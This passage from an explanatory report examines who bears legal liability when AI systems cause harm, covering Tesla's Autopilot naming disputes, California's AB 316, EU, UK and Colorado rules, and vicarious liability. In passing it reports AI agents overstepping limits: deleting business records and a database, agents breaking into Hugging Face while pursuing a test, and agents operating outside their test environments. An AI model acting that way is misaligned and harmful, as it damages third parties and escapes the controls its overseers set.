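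On February 17, 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, in time to avoid a suspension. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla renamed the feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". That had been the name of only one half of Autopilot, and Electrek reports that Tesla ended Autopilot as a standalone product in the US and Canada in January. So the change seems to have affected what buyers get as well as the name.

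Tesla still wants the finding removed. Four days before the DMV's announcement, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that customers were confused about whether the cars were safe without a human at the wheel. It also says the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016.

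The first argument is stronger than the second. A third of buyers being partly confused about what a car can do is different from a third thinking they can sleep in it, and the court must decide how much confusion the law requires. The second argument is weak evidence that the names were accurate, though a company might fairly complain if a regulator tolerated a name for years and then threatened its licence.

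### A regulator and a class of buyers

The DMV did not have to identify who had been misled, but a group of car buyers suing Tesla lost their class status in October 2026 because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim at issue. They say Tesla falsely claimed on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the appeals court did not decide whether the advertising was false and that the case is still pending. The buyers have since asked the full appeals court to clarify the standard, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

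The DMV could make Tesla change a name but won no money for buyers. The class action might have won them money, but thousands of people now each have to show what they read. Few are likely to find that worthwhile for a package that recently cost at most $8,000 as a single purchase.

### Laws written for names

In 2022, while the DMV's case was under way, California passed a law specifically about the names of Level 2 features. It bars carmakers and dealers from naming or describing such a feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. Dealers must also give buyers a notice of what the feature can and cannot do.

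The 2022 law took effect in 2023, after the advertising cited in the original accusation, and the DMV relied on the older rules. A name that breaks the new law would usually be misleading under the older rules too. The new law mainly narrows the question. Because it covers names explicitly, a seller can no longer argue that a name is only a brand.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising vehicles as self-driving and lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles. A business that uses a reserved term to promote an unauthorised vehicle to users commits a criminal offence. Marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely is also a criminal offence, even if it uses no reserved term.

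The Act does not list the reserved terms. In June 2025 the government began consulting on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". It planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so British sellers would not face the new offences until then.

Reserved words are easy to police under the British approach because their use depends on whether the government has authorised the vehicle, rather than on what customers think. The second offence is needed because a seller could otherwise avoid the list by inventing a new word or showing a driver reading a newspaper.

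Germany used general competition law. On July 14, 2020, a Munich court ruled that Tesla had misled customers by advertising "full potential for autonomous driving", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD*. A German association that polices unfair competition had brought the case. The ruling came from a first-instance court and was open to appeal, so it carries less authority than a higher court's decision would. The court found the claim misleading even though "potential", like "capability", can refer to something a car will do later.

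Regulators can also influence a product's name without a court, because they decide whether it can be sold. Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version of Tesla's software in April 2026 and stated that a vehicle using it "is not self-driving". In October, while seeking approval in other European countries, Tesla began calling the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* says that legislators forced the change, while Claims Journal presents it as a step Tesla took to help its application.

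Tesla used two names at once for closely related software, and chose the more modest one where it needed permission. The European version does less, which could justify a more modest name, but doesn't explain why only the American one is called "self-driving", since both need a supervising driver.

### Where the rules stop

These rules govern what a company tells customers. They do not stop it from describing the same system as a tool after a crash, and an accurate name makes that description more convincing. Fortune reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Benavides case argued that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed its willingness to mislead. A driver who crashes while using "Tesla Assisted Driving" will have a harder time blaming the name. That is fair to the driver if the name is clear, but it also helps a carmaker whose system lacks adequate safeguards.

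A finding under these rules can still hurt a company in court. Electrek thinks the DMV's ruling exposes Tesla to more liability in crash lawsuits, which would explain why Tesla is fighting an order it has already obeyed. Tesla may also be fighting it because it wants to present itself to investors as a robotaxi company.

Renaming a system also doesn't change the other things that can lead a driver to expect too much of it, such as a chief executive's prediction, an owner's video or months of uneventful trips. The DMV's accusation concerned written marketing and did not include Musk's interviews or forecasts.

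Few comparable rules exist outside vehicles. A software company can call its product an "autonomous agent", as Amazon did with Kiro, subject mainly to general advertising law of the kind the FTC used against DoNotPay. A naming rule for such products would need an agreed boundary. California could compare Tesla's words with the SAE levels, and everyone accepted that the cars were at Level 2, but the scales for software agents don't even measure the same things. A rule could base its boundary on the scale proposed by Feng and colleagues, for example by reserving "autonomous" for agents that finish a stated task at a stated success rate without a person's help. But customers often set an office agent's permissions, so the same product could qualify in one company and not in another.

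## Rules on who pays, whatever the system is called

Liability rules settle in advance who has to pay or which excuses a court will consider, so, unlike limits on product names, they can make it matter less how a company describes its system after a failure. Most of them address the excuse that the AI acted alone, and fewer address the claim that the user was in control.

### A defence that courts will not hear

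California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, the section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting as a defense that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to developers, deployers and users. The law defines AI broadly as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment, so it probably covers a car's driver assistance as well as a chatbot.

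Defendants keep every other defence and can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about the AI system. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators before their vote.

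In the mock jurors' data-loss case, an AI deleted a neighbour's business records while fixing a website. Under AB 316, a California company could not defend itself by saying that the AI had chosen to delete them. It could still argue, using much of the same evidence, that no careful developer would have foreseen the deletion. The plaintiff could answer by showing that the company had seen similar deletions in testing. AB 316 therefore moves the dispute from what the AI did to what the company knew. It doesn't make anyone liable by itself, because the plaintiff still has to prove carelessness, a defect or some other legal wrong.

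The ban may change few verdicts, since the Senate analysis found no defendant who had won with this defence. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada, and it wrongly attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, when the tribunal member wrote it. The bill's sponsors did not want to wait decades for courts to settle the question. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted.

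AB 316 also applies to users. Neither a Californian driver nor a carmaker sued over a crash can argue in defence that the car was driving itself. The driver can still present evidence that the carmaker sold a defective car, and the carmaker can present evidence that the driver was careless.

Utah passed a similar rule in 2024. A company accused of breaking a law that the state's consumer-protection division enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. The rule is narrower than California's because it doesn't apply to an ordinary negligence suit over a crash or a deleted database.

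### Defective products in Europe

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, no American jurisdiction has passed a strict liability rule specifically for AI products.

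A manufacturer gains little under this directive by saying that its system acted alone, because nobody has to show that a person made a bad decision. Having described the system as autonomous can even hurt the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts consider how the maker presented it, much as the Florida consumer test let jurors hear Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot. Courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so the maker of Matthias's lift could not avoid liability simply because the lift had taught itself. The maker could still avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence.

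The directive also limits how much a manufacturer gains by blaming the user. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount and must try to recover the third party's share itself. Under such a rule, a finding that the car at Key Largo was defective would have made Tesla liable to the two victims for all $129 million of their losses, not $42.57 million. But the manufacturer can pay less if the injured person was also at fault, so it can still save money by blaming a driver who was hurt. It can also cite the driver's duty to supervise as evidence that the car was not defective.

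Many AI failures fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for business or to data used for business. It would not help PocketOS recover the cost of its deleted database or Jake Moffatt recover an airfare. It also targets manufacturers, importers and others who supply a product, so a deployer that only uses someone else's AI is usually not liable under it.

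### A company that answers for the driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a self-driving car goes on the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer or software developer, responsible for keeping it to the legal safety standard. A person who sits where they could take control, but isn't driving, is the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts.

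The immunity ends when the car has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed for the handover has passed. The user is then responsible as an ordinary driver would be. A regulator can fine the authorised company or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false safety information, can be a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies.

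A separate 2018 law covers compensation. If an insured self-driving car injures a pedestrian while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. The pedestrian does not have to choose whether to blame the software or the person in the driver's seat. The insurer does not have to compensate the person in the driver's seat if the accident was entirely due to their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when they shouldn't have.

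These protections apply only if the car is authorised. Rafaela Vasquez would not have had the immunity because Uber's car was a prototype under test, and George McGee would not have had it because his Model S had only driver assistance. The British rule therefore settles the argument about who was driving in the clearest cases, but not for Level 2 cars.

### Dividing fault in Colorado

Colorado's rule covers software that influences who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care, a school place or a public benefit. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

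Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts that hear discrimination claims over such decisions divide the fault between developers and deployers. Suppose a landlord's screening software unlawfully rejects a tenant, the damages are $100,000, and a court puts 60 percent of the fault on the landlord and 40 percent on the developer. The developer owes $40,000. The law doesn't create joint and several liability, but it leaves any that already exists in place. Using the technology also does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" a legal duty, so the landlord cannot argue in defense that the software decided.

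The developer's own descriptions of its software help determine what it pays. It is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A developer that advertises its software as able to pick tenants without help therefore seems to accept liability for that use, even if it advises caution in the manual. If the developer never offered the software for choosing tenants, it owes nothing under this section, and the landlord is responsible for the misuse.

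The law also voids any contract clause that makes one of the two companies pay for the other's own discrimination, as long as the deployer used the software as intended. Without this rule, a large developer could accept its share of fault in court and then use its terms of service to make the landlord pay for it.

A deployer could instead try to avoid liability by saying that a person made the decision and the software only helped. The law still applies if the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. But it exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A deployer accused of discrimination would therefore have a reason to describe a ranking system as a summariser, and courts would have to look at what the system produced.

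Law firms disagree about how much Colorado's new AI law changes liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists joint and several liability as the rule under the state's earlier AI act, but Holland & Knight (2026) writes that the earlier act had no explicit liability framework. If Shook, Hardy & Bacon is right, the new law is easier on the company with the most money.

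### Treating the AI like an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. The employer pays even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. Some legal scholars suggest applying the same principle to AI, so that the deployer would be liable for the AI's share of the fault.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* explains that under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law written by legal experts, an employer is liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. The paper also describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent passed the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. An employee's small share of the fault can therefore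 decide whether a company has to pay everyone's share of the damages.

The main argument for extending the rule to AI is that a company would then be treated the same whether a person or an AI did the job. If a human clerk wrongly approves a payment, the shop has to pay for the mistake. If the shop could avoid paying when an AI refund agent made the same mistake, it would save money by replacing the clerk, even if the agent was no better at the work.

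The analogy with employers has a weakness, because employers are usually liable only for what employees do as part of their job. A deployer could argue that an agent that broke into another company's systems was acting outside its job, which would make the description of the agent as autonomous relevant again. The argument would be weak for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they were trying to complete a test that OpenAI had given them. It could be stronger for an agent whose actions had no connection to its task.

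Courts have not generally adopted the employee rule for AI, but some have used related ideas. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised what its agent did. In a case against Workday, which makes recruiting software, a court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Under this theory, describing software as doing an employer's job can make the developer liable as well as the employer.

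### One loss under different rules

The leaked-manuscript case from the mock-juror study, which involved a $100,000 loss, shows how much money depends on these rules. The table starts from three jurors' first answers, which assigned 10 percent of the fault to the novelist, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. It shows what each party pays, to the nearest $100, when the AI's share goes to different parties.

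| Where the AI's share goes | Novelist bears | Deployer pays | Editor pays | Most the deployer could have to pay under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer, as with an employee | $10,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| To all three in proportion | $11,800 | $47,100 | $41,200 | $88,200 |
| Jurors shift to 25, 30 and 45 percent | $25,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

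If the editor has no money, the novelist can collect only from the deployer. Under proportionate liability, the jurors' shift then leaves the novelist with $25,000 less than under the employee rule. Under joint and several liability, the loss is $15,000, because the novelist can collect the editor's share from the deployer but can't collect damages for the extra 15 points of fault that the jurors put on the novelist.

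*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* proposes joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly and together cause a single harm. Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise use proportionate liability, already make a similar exception for toxic spills. The proposal would reduce the harm when blame leaks onto users, but not when it leaks onto victims. Adding the employee rule would deal with both if jurors also left the victim's share of the blame unchanged.

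### The FTC chairman's objection to "rogue" agents

On September 25, 2026, at a Reuters event in Austin, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued against treating AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa quotes him promising to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

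The records of the PocketOS and Hugging Face failures don't fully support that last claim, because in both cases agents did things nobody had told them to do. Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on it, though, since a company can be responsible for an agent that disobeys if the company gave it too much access or set up too weak a barrier.

Ferguson's comparison with tools also doesn't specify who "someone" is. If the person who gives the instruction is responsible, a company could use his argument to blame its customers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains that Ferguson objected to penalising a developer for deception that other people might commit with a general-purpose tool. The same day, Ferguson supported the case against DoNotPay for its own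 claims about its AI. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

Ferguson's remarks are not based on any new statute, rule or court decision, and he said this was not the time for new laws. But they suggest how the FTC might use its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments.

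Existing powers may not be enough in criminal cases. At a Senate hearing that week, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that the main federal hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks in and no human meant it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, even when a civil court could make the company pay. Describing an agent as autonomous can therefore still protect people from conviction. AB 316 does not change that, because it bars a defence in civil cases and does not establish criminal intent.

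### Objections to making companies pay

Businesses argue that heavier liability will slow innovation, especially at small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raises a similar objection in the Tesla appeal. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* accepts that its proposal would burden smaller developers and deployers, but argues that stronger incentives to prevent harm would justify slower innovation. That is a judgment rather than a measured result.

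This cost depends on the rule. AB 316 removes a defence that nobody is known to have won with, so it should deter few useful products. Strict liability raises costs even for careful makers. But the harm costs money under every rule, and without liability the victims pay, including people who never chose to use the product, such as Naibel Benavides Leon.

Companies also object to paying for what users do. In the table's first row, a deployer that was 55 percent at fault, counting the AI's share, could have to pay $90,000, of which $35,000 is the editor's share. The deployer can try to recover the $35,000 from the editor, so the rule mainly changes who bears the loss when the editor can't pay. The proposed exception would apply only to deployers that were careless. Its supporters also point out that the mock jurors rarely raised a deployer's fault just to help a victim collect, though at least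 one seems to have done so.

The objection is stronger for a small deployer. A shop that buys a refund agent cannot inspect its model, yet the employee rule would make the shop pay for the model's mistakes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* suggests that developers and deployers can divide such costs by contract, since both are usually companies. That works for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a shop normally has to accept the developer's terms as written. Letting the victim sue both the developer and the shop, as the Workday ruling and the Colorado law do for discrimination, would protect the shop better.

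Another worry is that nobody will insure the risk. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court defended strict liability in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling*, arguing that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Insurance works best when insurers can base prices on many past claims and when losses happen separately. AI has few past claims, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of deployers at once. Some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. According to the California Senate analysis, public agencies using AI might pay more for insurance under AB 316.

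High premiums are partly useful because they are a sign to a company that its system is dangerous or untested. If no insurer will offer cover at any price, a legal limit on damages or a shared fund could keep the market going. Leaving the loss with victims doesn't make it insurable either, since most people have no insurance against a chatbot's mistakes. Britain chose a middle course for self-driving cars by relying on motor insurance, which owners already have to buy.

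### Blaming the user after these rules

The table shows how far each rule limits the two descriptions that companies use after a failure.

| Rule | "The AI acted on its own" | "The user was in control" |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Barred as a defence, but a defendant can argue that the harm was unforeseeable | Allowed as evidence of someone else's fault |
| EU directive | Irrelevant if the product was defective | Can't reduce a bystander's claim; can reduce an injured user's claim or help to show there was no defect |
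| UK Act | Doesn't relieve the authorised company | Fails while the feature is on; works after a missed handover and in cars with driver assistance |
| Colorado's law | Barred as an excuse | Works for a developer if the deployer used the software in a way it never offered |
| AI as employee | Fails if the agent was doing its job | Works for the user's own share of fault |

Most of these rules still give some weight to a company's description of its system as a tool, because that description is often true. A user who ignores a clear warning or orders an illegal image deserves some of the blame, and a law that banned companies from saying so would be unfair to them. But the same description also helps companies that gave the user too little time, training or information to control the system.

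Contracts protect companies less against outsiders. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that terms between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look past a disclaimer if the company designed or controlled the agent in practice. A user's permission doesn't always protect a company either. In March 2026 a federal court provisionally blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the customers had asked for it. Perplexity's appeal was pending in June.

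Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" suggests a way to test whether a person was really in control. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the original evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. The law uses this definition to give people a chance to have unfavourable decisions reviewed, where that is commercially reasonable. A court could apply the same test before accepting that an employee was responsible for an AI's mistake. Rafaela Vasquez had the authority and training to brake, but an employee who approves 500 automated decisions an hour has no time to look at the evidence.

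### What logging duties add

Applying a rule about who pays requires evidence of what happened, and the company usually holds it, as Air Canada and Tesla did. Logging duties are meant to ensure that the evidence exists before anyone has a reason to get rid of it.

Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. The records the law mentions include the software's version number and a list of changes to it. These could show whether a company changed its product between two descriptions of it, but not what the software did in a particular case.

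Colorado also requires the deployer to tell a person, in plain language and within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, what role the software played. This duty may be more useful because it makes the deployer describe the system before most lawsuits begin. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that its software scored the application and later tells a court that a loan officer decided alone, the applicant can show the court both statements.

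For software agents, Zweifel-Keegan reads Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" as a signal that companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. A log that also recorded the agent's actions would provide answers to most of the four questions about who controlled a system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, if a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

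Since 2017, German road traffic law has addressed disputes over who was driving by requiring cars with automated driving to record the time and place whenever control passes between the human and the system, the system asks the human to take over, or the system malfunctions. The rule does not apply to driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, because the human legally counts as the driver throughout. It would not have required a record that Autopilot switched itself off less than two seconds before the impact at Key Largo.
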